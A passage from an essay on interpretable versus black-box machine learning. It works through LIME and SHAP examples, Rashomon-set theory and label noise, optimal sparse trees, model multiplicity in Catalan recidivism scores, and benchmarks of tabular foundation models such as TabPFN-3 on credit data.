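The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports a related example from Hinton, that people and neural networks can both read a handwritten number without being able to say how. However, anyone can check the network's answer by looking at the number, which isn't possible with a prediction of a patient's ten-year stroke risk. Rudin and colleagues similarly think interpretability is probably unnecessary where a person can verify or correct the output, as when software outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan.

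### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained are a strong argument against banning black boxes altogether. But they object that London moves too quickly from accurate predictions to better health. A prediction helps a patient only if a doctor responds to it well, and accuracy figures don't measure how people respond to algorithms. Experts sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they have watched it make a small mistake or cannot understand it.

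A made-up example shows how this could reverse London's conclusion. Of 100 patients with a disease, a black box detects 90, and doctors act on 80% of its warnings, so 72 patients get treatment. A readable model detects 87, but doctors act on 90% of its warnings, so about 78 get treatment. The result depends on how much more often doctors follow the readable model. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that a less accurate but readable model may lead to better health in some cases, and they do not cite a trial in which one did.

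They also argue that some doctors do not need maximum accuracy. In interviews about software for examining tissue samples, some pathologists wanted it to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves, and one said it did not have to be very accurate for that. Patients may disagree. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard acknowledge a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

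Two of the three, Sparrow and Hatherley, had earlier raised an objection that does not depend on health outcomes. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2019) argues that patients want to make or share decisions about their own care, and need reasons they can follow to do so. But a patient can make an informed choice about lithium from its known benefits and side effects, without knowing how it works. The argument is more convincing when a model's output leads a hospital to treat one person differently from another. A person who loses a place in intensive care may want to dispute the reason, which they cannot do if they are given only an accuracy figure.

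### How LIME explains one prediction

Post hoc explanation methods are meant to explain a black box's predictions without replacing it. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one such method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), in 2016. It approximates the black box near a single case with a simple model, usually a weighted sum.

Take an invented black box that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital from two yes-or-no inputs.

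| Heart failure | Earlier admission | Black box's risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

A real model would have too many inputs for anyone to print such a table. The patient in question has heart failure and an earlier admission, so the risk is 60%. LIME explains it in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the patient, here by switching one or both inputs to "no".
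2. It runs the black box on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the patient.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the black box's outputs, so that errors on the most similar copies count most.

In symbols, LIME picks b₀, b₁ and b₂ to minimise the sum, over all copies, of

weight × (black box's risk − b₀ − b₁ × heart failure − b₂ × earlier admission)²,

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the unaltered patient has weight 1, copies with one change have weight ½, and the copy with two changes has weight ¼. The best fit is then b₀ = 1.1, b₁ = 23.3 and b₂ = 33.3. LIME would report that heart failure adds about 23 percentage points to the risk and the earlier admission about 33.

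These numbers depend on the weights. If all four rows count equally, they are 20 and 30. If the copies with one change count far more than the copy with two, they approach 30 and 40, the drops in this patient's risk when each input is switched off alone. The black box is the same in every case, and no choice of weights is obviously correct. The approximation is also inexact, since with the original weights it gives the patient a risk of 57.8%, not 60%.

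### How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from a baseline, adds the patient's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the model's output. Because the change can depend on the order, SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

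Suppose the baseline is a patient with neither condition, whose risk is 10%. There are 50 percentage points to divide.

| Order | Heart failure adds | Earlier admission adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Earlier admission first | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The two contributions add up to exactly 50. With p inputs, the general formula for the contribution of input j is

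φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest take values from the baseline. A model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets of inputs. A version called KernelSHAP therefore estimates the contributions from a sample of sets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them faster.

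For the same patient and the same black box, the answer depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a population spread evenly over the four rows of the first table, the average risk is 30% and only 30 points remain to divide. Heart failure then gets 12.5 points and the earlier admission gets 17.5.

SHAP values also don't show how inputs interact. In the invented model, having both conditions adds 20 points beyond their separate effects, and SHAP splits this extra risk equally between them. A different model might always add 20 points for heart failure and 30 for an earlier admission. With the first baseline, this patient's SHAP values would be the same for both models. But without heart failure, the patient's risk would fall to 30% in the first model and only to 40% in the second. Reading SHAP's "20" as the effect of removing heart failure would therefore be wrong for the first model, where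 the risk would fall by 30 points.

### Whether an explanation can be faithful

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can never be completely faithful to the black box. If it matched everything the black box computes, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people cannot rely on the explanations and therefore cannot rely on the black box either.

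This is too strong as a claim about every explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Without the earlier admission, the model would have put this patient's risk at 20%" is exactly true of the invented model, even though it does not replace the model, but it reveals little about the next patient.

The 90% figure also covers two different failures. When an explanation is a simpler model, anyone can compare its output with the black box's and see where they disagree. The harder problem, which Rudin also raises, is that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, so agreement on the output doesn't show that the explanation names the right inputs. Rudin and colleagues' example is ProPublica's regression, where race helped to predict COMPAS scores although COMPAS itself may not have used race.

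An explanation can also be wrong, so when one looks absurd, people cannot easily tell whether the black box made a mistake or the explanation misdescribed a sensible calculation. Some explanations also leave out the important part, which is how the model used the information. Rudin and colleagues compare saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, to an estate agent who says that a house's price came from its roof and backyard but not how they affected it. An interpretable agent would show comparable houses and explain the differences in price.

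### The defence of imperfect explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026), published in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, answers these critics. It argues that explanations can be useful even though they only approximate the black box, and it rejects the idea that the black-box problem needs a single solution. It does not retract the claim in the 2022 reply to London, which Hatherley co-wrote, that post hoc methods could not yet resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability.

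Scientists often learn from models they know to be false in detail, such as idealisations and simulations. In the same way, an approximate explanation may help a doctor predict how a black box's output would change if a patient's data changed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring call this functional understanding, and cite an experiment in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions. In another, saliency maps made radiologists working with an AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. They acknowledge that in other experiments explanations had no benefit or made people rely too much on the AI.

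Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring add that human experts' explanations often do not match the process that produced their judgements, and can be biased or inspire too much confidence. Hospitals rely on them anyway, so they see no reason to demand more of software. This is a fair reply to someone who would replace a black box with a doctor's unaided judgement, but not to Rudin, who would replace it with a model that people can read directly. If such a model is equally accurate, the fact that doctors also rationalise is no reason to choose the black box.

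Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring would combine explanations with other safeguards. Doctors could receive information about the developers' design decisions, the training data, the system's reliability and its known failure cases. Software could make doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see its advice, and show several explanations instead of one. Much of this is closer to London's demand for testing than to LIME or SHAP. These safeguards make the position more plausible, but they also mean the explanation no longer has to justify the decision alone.

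### Predicting from explanations alone

In September 2026, two studies measured how much of a model such explanations convey. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to make predictions from the explanation alone. For each input, they averaged its SHAP contributions over training cases with similar values of that input, which gave them a curve. To predict a new case, they added up the heights of the curves at that case's input values. They did the same with LIME and with partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one input changes.

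They used 13 real data sets, eight of them with a yes-or-no outcome. The AUROC results were:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four model types) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think this evidence tends to count against Rudin's position but does not settle the debate. The black box was the most accurate model, and the SHAP curves showed nearly as much as the GAM did. They conclude that a user can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown.

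The results can also be read less favourably. The predictor built from SHAP adds up one curve per input, so it is a GAM, and it performs slightly worse than the GAM fitted directly. Its curves cannot show interactions between inputs, which Selbæk and Hammer consider the source of the black box's remaining advantage. A user who studies the curves therefore learns about as much as they would from the directly fitted GAM, but does not learn why the black box performs better.

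The GAM did worse than the black box by 0.017 on these data, but an interpretable model would not necessarily lose that much. The GAM had no terms for pairs of inputs, which an EBM can include while remaining readable. Also, only some of the data sets concerned breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease, while others concerned wine quality, spam and speech sounds.

Selbæk and Hammer also measured how well the curves reproduced the black boxes' outputs. SHAP's curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in those outputs and LIME's for 54%. When the researchers rescaled the curves to fit better, SHAP rose to 82% and LIME to 76%. Much of LIME's problem was therefore that it understated the size of effects. The test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because its contributions for a single patient add up exactly to the model's output, and averaging them into curves loses some of that detail.

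Selbæk and Hammer also tested the scores that researchers use to grade explanations. They shuffled the values along each curve, which made the explanations worthless, and checked whether each score rated the originals as better. A measure called faithfulness correlation did so 99.8% of the time. The rate was only 35% for another measure, called infidelity, and less than 30% for two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs. A good score on any of the last three measures is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is right.

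The software used to explain a model can also be misleading. Selbæk and Hammer found that, for some tasks, the standard LIME program stores two copies of its results with opposite signs. A programmer who picks the obvious copy reverses every explanation, so inputs that raise the output appear to lower it. The two researchers caught the mistake during development and wrote an automatic check for it.

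### Checking explanations against a model with a known answer

Researchers have no exact account of a black box against which to check an explanation. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, therefore tested explanation methods on an interpretable model. They trained an EBM on a large US health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. Because an EBM adds up separate terms, they could calculate exactly how important each input was overall. They then applied LIME and KernelSHAP to the EBM as if it were a black box and compared the resulting rankings of the inputs with the exact ranking.

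Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of inputs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. LIME levelled off at about 0.63, however large the sample, so it put about 81% of pairs in the right order. KernelSHAP rose from 0.724 with a sample of 25 to 0.870 with 500, or about 93% of pairs. TreeSHAP reached 0.884, but they applied it to an XGBoost model and compared the result with the EBM's importances, so some of the remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference between the two models.

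They also compared LIME's ten most important inputs with the EBM's. The overlap, which is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.45. They describe this as getting roughly half of the top ten wrong, but LIME got about four wrong, since two lists of ten with six inputs in common have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43.

That is still a serious error rate if a hospital wants to know what drives its model. However, the study tested rankings for the whole survey, while LIME is designed to explain single predictions. Its local weights may also measure something slightly different from the EBM's importances, so some disagreements may not be mistakes. KernelSHAP did much better on the same model and might be good enough for a user who only needs a rough ranking of the inputs.

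## Why accurate simple models often exist

A hospital does not need LIME or SHAP if its staff can read the model directly and the model predicts well enough. Rudin expects such a model to exist for most tabular problems, partly from experience, such as the manhole project, and partly because of a mathematical argument. The argument starts from the fact that, for many data sets, a large number of different models have almost the same error.

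### The Rashomon set

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. An early example came from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company now called FICO and published a comment on Breiman's paper. As Rudin recounts, Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on the test data. His scorecard also did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception.

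Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed a way to measure the effect. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels of questions. Let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

In words, it contains every model in the class whose loss is at most θ above the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is this good:

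Rashomon ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F.

If the class is finite, the size of a set is the number of models in it. Suppose a builder considers 10,000 possible scorecards, the best of which misclassifies 30% of the training cases, and sets θ at one percentage point. If 200 scorecards misclassify 31% or less, they form the Rashomon set, and the ratio is 200/10,000, or 0.02.

### From many good models to a simple one

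A large Rashomon set need not contain a simple model, since all 200 good scorecards in the example might use 40 inputs. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore looked for conditions under which it must. Their theorem concerns a class of complex models, F₂, and a simpler class inside it, F₁. For example, F₂ could be all weighted sums of 50 inputs, and F₁ the point scores with at most five inputs and whole-number points. The distance between two models measures how much their outputs differ. The theorem has three assumptions:

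1. The loss is smooth. If two models are a distance δ apart, their losses differ by at most Kδ, where K is a constant.
2. Simple models approximate complex ones. For every complex model in the Rashomon set, there is a simple model within distance δ.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain balls of radius δ. A ball consists of one model and all the models in F₂ within δ of it.

The proof uses a ball of radius δ that lies inside the Rashomon set. By the second assumption, there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre, so that model is in the ball and therefore in the Rashomon set. If B such balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least B simple models.

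Suppose that K is 1, δ is 0.02, θ is 0.05 and the best complex model has a loss of 0.20. Every model within 0.02 of it has a loss of at most 0.22, which is below the limit of 0.25. All of these models are therefore in the Rashomon set, and at least one of them is simple.

This example depends mainly on the second assumption. If every good complex model has a simple one close to it, a good simple model follows almost immediately. Whether the assumption holds depends on the problem. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list known results on how well one type of function can approximate another. One result covers functions that split the input space into N fixed pieces and give a single prediction in each, much as a decision tree does. For a smooth target with d inputs, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many pieces, which is 32 times as many for five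 inputs and about a million times as many for 20. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a tree that people can read, unless only a few inputs matter. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) treats approximating complex models with small trees as a mathematical problem in its own right.

The smoothness assumption also excludes the most familiar measure of error, the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. That number can jump after a tiny change in the model, because moving a predicted risk from 49.9% to 50.1% can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

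They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public data sets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data. Wherever the ratio was large, the five kinds of model were within about five percentage points of one another in accuracy. The models sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, too. A difference of five percentage points is also large for a hospital or a court.

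The "large" ratios were only about 10⁻³⁷ percent, probably in large part because of how models are counted. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, each of which predicts yes or no. The chance of getting one particular set of predictions at random is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ percent. The bad models include vast numbers of trees with sensible splits but random predictions at their leaves. The ratios are useful for comparing data sets, but their absolute size is weak evidence that good models are rare.

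Practitioners can easily test whether a simple model is worth looking for by running several standard algorithms on the data set. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and the search is worth the extra effort.

### How noise favours simple models

The theorem does not explain why Rashomon sets would be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that one cause is label noise. Some of this noise comes from clerical errors, and some from chance events in people's lives, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job.

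An invented example shows the basic effect. A complex model is wrong about 5% of cases and a simple model about 10%. Someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. If a model's true error is e and a share ρ of the labels is flipped, its measured error is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e.

The complex model now appears to be wrong in 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 23% of cases, and the simple one in 26%. With 500 test cases, the complex model's measured error rate p also has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500).

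| Labels | Complex model | Simple model | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 0.97 points | 5.1 |
| 20% flipped | 23% | 26% | 3 points | 1.88 points | 1.6 |

The gap was obvious before the flipping, but afterwards it could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same 500 cases gives a more precise comparison. If the simple model makes all of the complex model's mistakes and some of its own, the gap falls only from 5.1 to 3.0 standard errors of the difference. Noise still hides much of the complex model's advantage, but the effect is smaller than in the table.

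Semenova, Chen and colleagues trace a path from noise to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. They prove this for any fixed model as the share of flipped labels rises towards one half. In the example, the variance of the complex model's loss goes from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05 to 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18.
2. Greater variance makes training results less reliable, so models tend to do worse on new cases than on the training data.
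3. Analysts see this drop in cross-validation and switch to a simpler class of models. In an experiment on four real data sets, the best depth for a CART tree fell as the researchers added noise.
4. A larger share of the models in a simpler class are good. Each extra level of a decision tree creates bad trees faster than good ones, and the ratio fell with complexity on all 19 data sets they examined.

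They also found a more direct effect of noise. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and listed all the good sparse trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose as more labels were flipped.

The argument has gaps. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that experiments support the link between noise and large Rashomon sets better than their theorems do. The fourth step compares models only with the best in their own class, so the evidence that a simple class matches a complex one has to come from the cross-validation in the third step. The steps also produce simpler models, but people can't always read them. When the researchers added noise to the data, the best number of boosted trees fell, but a sum of 30 trees is still a black box.

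The accuracy lost by using a simple model also depends on the type of noise. If the noise is real randomness in what people do, nobody can predict it, and a court that uses the simple model gives up only the smaller gap in accuracy. If the noise comes from recording errors, the complex model in the example is still right about 95% of people and the simple one about 90%. An analyst who trusts the noisy test would treat the models as nearly equal and could lose five percentage points of real accuracy by choosing the simple one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are wrong, so this loss is a practical concern.

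Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) proved in *Data as a Lever* that, under certain assumptions, when two versions of a data set differ in a single case, the harder version has the smaller Rashomon set. This seems to contradict the noise argument, but they define a good model by a fixed limit on its loss, while Semenova and colleagues measure from the best model available. In the invented example, a fixed limit of 12% admits both models before the flipping and neither afterwards. A limit of four points above the best model excludes the simple model before the flipping and admits it afterwards. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi consider a fixed limit right for comparing versions of the same data, because cleaning the data should not change what counts as a good model. The relative definition is the right one for judging whether a simple model can match a black box.

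### Finding the simple model

Even if a good simple model exists, an algorithm may miss it. CART, the algorithm behind Breiman's low grade for trees, is greedy. It picks the question that looks best at the current step, repeats this in each branch, and never replaces a bad choice.

Suppose a treatment works only for patients who have exactly one of two genes. Half of the patients with the first gene respond, as do half of those without it, and the same is true of the second gene. Asking about either gene alone therefore seems useless. A greedy algorithm may start instead with an irrelevant question that happens to separate a few cases, even though asking about both genes would give a perfect tree with four leaves.

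GOSDT, which Rudin and others published in 2020, does for trees what CORELS does for rule lists. It finds the tree with the smallest total of average loss and a penalty on the number of leaves, without having to check every tree. Rudin and colleagues compare the two algorithms on a standard test problem called Monk 2:

| Algorithm | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.7% | 69.4% |
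| GOSDT | 9 | 81.1% | 73.2% |

The optimised tree is both smaller and more accurate, but this is one artificial problem, chosen to illustrate the point. Its labels follow an exact rule (a case is positive if exactly two of its six attributes have their first value), so a perfect model exists. The nine-leaf tree still gets more than a quarter of the test cases wrong.

Finding the best decision tree is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large version of it in a reasonable time. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues reported that the best methods could handle data sets with thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. Numerical inputs make the search much harder because the algorithm has to turn them into yes-or-no questions. An age column with 60 different values, for example, becomes 59 inputs, one for each possible cutoff. In 2025, Rudin wrote that algorithms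 could find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets, and could list every good tree for a data set.

The best point score can still be hard to find. Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, looked for a score to replace RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They ran their solver ten times, for four hours each time, and it never proved that it had found the best score. But most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes, and the resulting scores were nearly as accurate as the black-box model CatBoost. On people released in 2019, their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy for reoffenders and for non-reoffenders) was 70.0%, against 70.7% for CatBoost. CatBoost had led by 2.3 points on the training data. Its lead should shrink on new cases if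 the noise argument is right, although the training data also contained a much higher share of reoffenders. An unfinished search can produce a useful model, but if it doesn't, the builder cannot tell whether a better simple model exists.

### Problems with little noise

The noise argument is much weaker when the inputs almost completely determine the label. Rudin's example is image recognition, because a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. She thinks this is why complex neural networks dominate vision and language but have made no progress on many noisy problems. She also says they cannot make progress there, which goes further than the theory, because the theorem gives conditions under which a simple model is as good but does not show that every noisy tabular dataset meets them.

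A bound from Semenova and colleagues shows how noise affects the variety of good models. If the best model has error L, two good models disagree on average on at most this share of the cases:

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ.

When θ is one percentage point, the limit on how much the models' predictions can differ is 45% if the best model is wrong about 30% of cases, but only 6% if it is wrong about 1%. Accurate models can't differ much in what they predict, so it is less likely that one of them is simple.

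There can still be many good models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training pools of neural networks with different random starting weights and other random variations. On easy image data sets, such as handwritten digits, every network in the pool was in the Rashomon set even when the tolerance was small. All of these good models were neural networks, so having many of them did not produce a simple one. Interpretable neural networks for images exist, but researchers designed them to be interpretable, and the Rashomon argument does not explain their success.

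### Equally good models that disagree

A large Rashomon set also makes decisions harder to justify. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about up to 20% of them. If a court picks one of the two, some people's risk ratings depend on an arbitrary choice.

Singh and Castillo compared 78 point scores for Catalan prisoners, all within one percentage point of the best error they had found. The scores gave very different weights to the same inputs, but two picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions for people released in 2019. All 78 scores agreed for about 70% of these people. For the rest, the prediction depended on which score was used, and most of them were close to the cutoff.

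To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo derived the lowest agreement that is mathematically possible. For K models that are wrong about a given person μ times on average, the average agreement between two models is at least

1 − [μ(K − μ) − r(1 − r)] / [K(K − 1)/2],

where r is the fractional part of μ. Agreement is lowest when the mistakes are spread evenly over everyone. If 78 models are each wrong about 35% of people, which is roughly the error of the Catalan scores, the formula gives 54%. The real scores agreed far more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

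That is reassuring, but the true amount of disagreement could be greater. The 78 scores are only those the solver found, and including more could raise the number of people with conflicting predictions but not lower it. Singh and Castillo also required the scores to have similar error rates across groups and to follow rules about which inputs may raise or lower the risk, which may have made the scores more alike. They note that earlier studies often found substantial disagreement, including on the COMPAS data.

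Choices about the data can matter as much as the choice of model. Ganesh and colleagues studied models that predict income from data with missing values. The share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing values.

Black boxes have the same problem, which also affects their explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models with nearly identical accuracy produced contradictory explanations. For example, the same input could raise the prediction in one model and lower it in another. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many possible models. This objection partly applies to interpretable models too. A prisoner can read the point score that kept him in prison and check the arithmetic, but an equally accurate score might have given different reasons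 or a different answer.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 scores assigns, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a single point score, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy improved from 65% to 71%, largely because most people in the test did not reoffend. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a society weighs needless detention against new crimes.

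The policy is also less convenient than a short score, because a prisoner would need all 78 scores to check that he had received the lowest rating. Publishing so many models can also expose the people in the training data. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved that a single small tree can reveal only a limited amount about its training data, and that this limit rises roughly in proportion to the number of leaves. Each further tree can give an attacker more information about the same records. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, the training data became easier to reconstruct as the published trees grew more diverse.

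A diverse set of good models helps if someone tampers with the inputs. Hsu, Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can seriously degrade a rule list's performance by changing one input per case when each rule tests a single condition. An institution with many good models can switch to one that the attack does not affect, without retraining.

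## How accuracy compares on tabular data

The Rashomon argument gives reasons to expect a good simple model to exist for noisy data, but only measurements can show how often one does. On many tabular data sets, an interpretable model comes within about one percentage point of boosted trees. The stronger claim that black boxes bring no benefit is harder to defend now that tabular foundation models exist. In a 2026 comparison of credit models, one of them beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets. The comparison included no EBM or other GAM, so we don't know how much a better interpretable model would have narrowed the gap.

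### The 2019 review of clinical models

The best-known evidence for the "no benefit" claim is a 2019 review by Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. They found 71 studies that had used both logistic regression and a machine-learning method to predict patients' diagnoses or outcomes, with 282 direct comparisons in total. The machine-learning methods were usually classification trees, random forests, neural networks or support vector machines. About two thirds of the studies had possible flaws in how they tested their models.

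Christodoulou and colleagues measured the gap in AUROC between machine learning and logistic regression on the logit scale, ln(AUROC / (1 − AUROC)). The average gap was 0.00 in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias and 0.34 in favor of machine learning in the 137 at high risk. If logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.75, a gap of 0.34 puts machine learning at 0.81.

The review's average difference of zero had a 95% confidence interval of −0.18 to 0.18. If a logistic regression scored 0.75, that interval would put the competing model between 0.71 and 0.78. The average also combined strong methods with weak ones, including single classification trees, which are not black boxes when they are small. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer. The review is good evidence that replacing logistic regression with some machine-learning method did not usually help on clinical tables of that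 size. It is weaker evidence about the best black-box model, and it predates TabPFN.

### How a tabular foundation model predicts

The tables on which TabPFN's developers pretrain it are artificial, and there are millions of them. The developers hide some of the labels in each table, and the network learns to fill them in from the other rows. For a real table, it approximates

p(y* | x*, D),

the probability of each label y* for a new case with inputs x*, given the labelled cases D. An ordinary model learns only from D. A foundation model also uses patterns it learned from the artificial tables, which should help most when D is small.

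This may weaken the step in the noise argument where analysts switch to simpler models because complex ones overfit noisy data. A network that has already learned what tables tend to look like may overfit less.

Researchers can partly explain how these black-box models make predictions. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that one version, TabPFNv2, behaves much like a weighted vote. It gives most of the weight to a few labelled rows and tends to predict the label they share. On 49 data sets, the vote alone averaged 80.4% accuracy, against 85.4% for the whole network. A loan officer could therefore see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

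### TabPFN-3 on credit data

Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 data sets of loans. The smallest had 1,000 borrowers and the largest 532,428, and between 6.7% and 40% of them defaulted. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. Some of the average results were:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 |
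| TabICLv2 (another foundation model) | 0.760 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.747 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.740 |
| Random forest | 0.739 |
| XGBoost | 0.725 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 |
| The first TabPFN | 0.703 |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets and CatBoost on 13. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, it ranks about 15 more pairs correctly than CatBoost, 39 more than XGBoost and 50 more than logistic regression. On the logit scale of the 2019 review, its lead over logistic regression is about 0.26, which is outside the review's interval for the average method. The two results are compatible, because TabPFN-3 was the best of 33 methods and the loans are not clinical data. But it is no longer safe to cite the review as if it covered current models.

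The lead over boosted trees is recent. The first TabPFN did worse than logistic regression on these loans, and TabPFNv2, described in *Nature* in January 2025, did worse than CatBoost. TabPFNv2 had beaten boosted trees in its developers' tests on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

When Baesens and colleagues cut their larger data sets down to 750 borrowers, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700, while CatBoost (0.677) and logistic regression (0.673) were almost level, consistent with older evidence that simple models do relatively well on small data sets. With 30,000 borrowers, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost shrank to 0.009. TabPFN-3 also stayed ahead when the researchers removed defaulters. With a default rate of 15%, it had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.716 for logistic regression. When only one borrower in 400 defaulted, the figures were 0.718, 0.683 and 0.689, so logistic regression lost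 the least. The researchers created these small data sets by reducing large ones, and a portfolio that is small to begin with may behave differently.

The gap was wider in predicting what share of a loan the lender would lose after a default. On seven data sets, TabPFN-3 explained an average of 54% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%. A linear model is a poor choice for this task because lenders often recover nearly everything or nearly nothing.

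Logistic regression had better overall calibration. Averaged over the 14 data sets, its predicted default rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every data set, by 1.4 points on average. This error matters if a bank uses the predictions to decide how much capital to hold, but not if it only ranks applicants. Standard methods can recalibrate a model's outputs.

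Logistic regression is the main interpretable model among the 33, and a GAM might do better because it can fit curved relationships. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, a GAM closed half of the gap between a linear model and the black boxes. If it did the same on these loans, it would score about 0.74, roughly level with a random forest and 0.025 behind TabPFN-3. This is only a guess, and running an EBM on the same data would show whether it is right.

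### Reading a gap between two models

TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost varied widely between data sets, with an average of 0.015 and a median of 0.010. Its AUROC was 5.9% higher than CatBoost's on one private portfolio of 100,000 loans, but only 0.2% higher on a public data set of 80,000. CatBoost won on the second-largest data set, which had 307,511 loans. A lender needs to know the gap on its own portfolio, and that gap may be several times the average or zero.

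Results also depend on tuning, which means choosing settings such as the depth of the trees. Baesens and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for each method that needed tuning and ran the foundation models with their default settings. LightGBM and XGBoost both boost trees, yet their results differed by 0.022, more than TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost. TabPFN-3's large lead over XGBoost may therefore be due as much to how XGBoost was set up here as to boosted trees in general.

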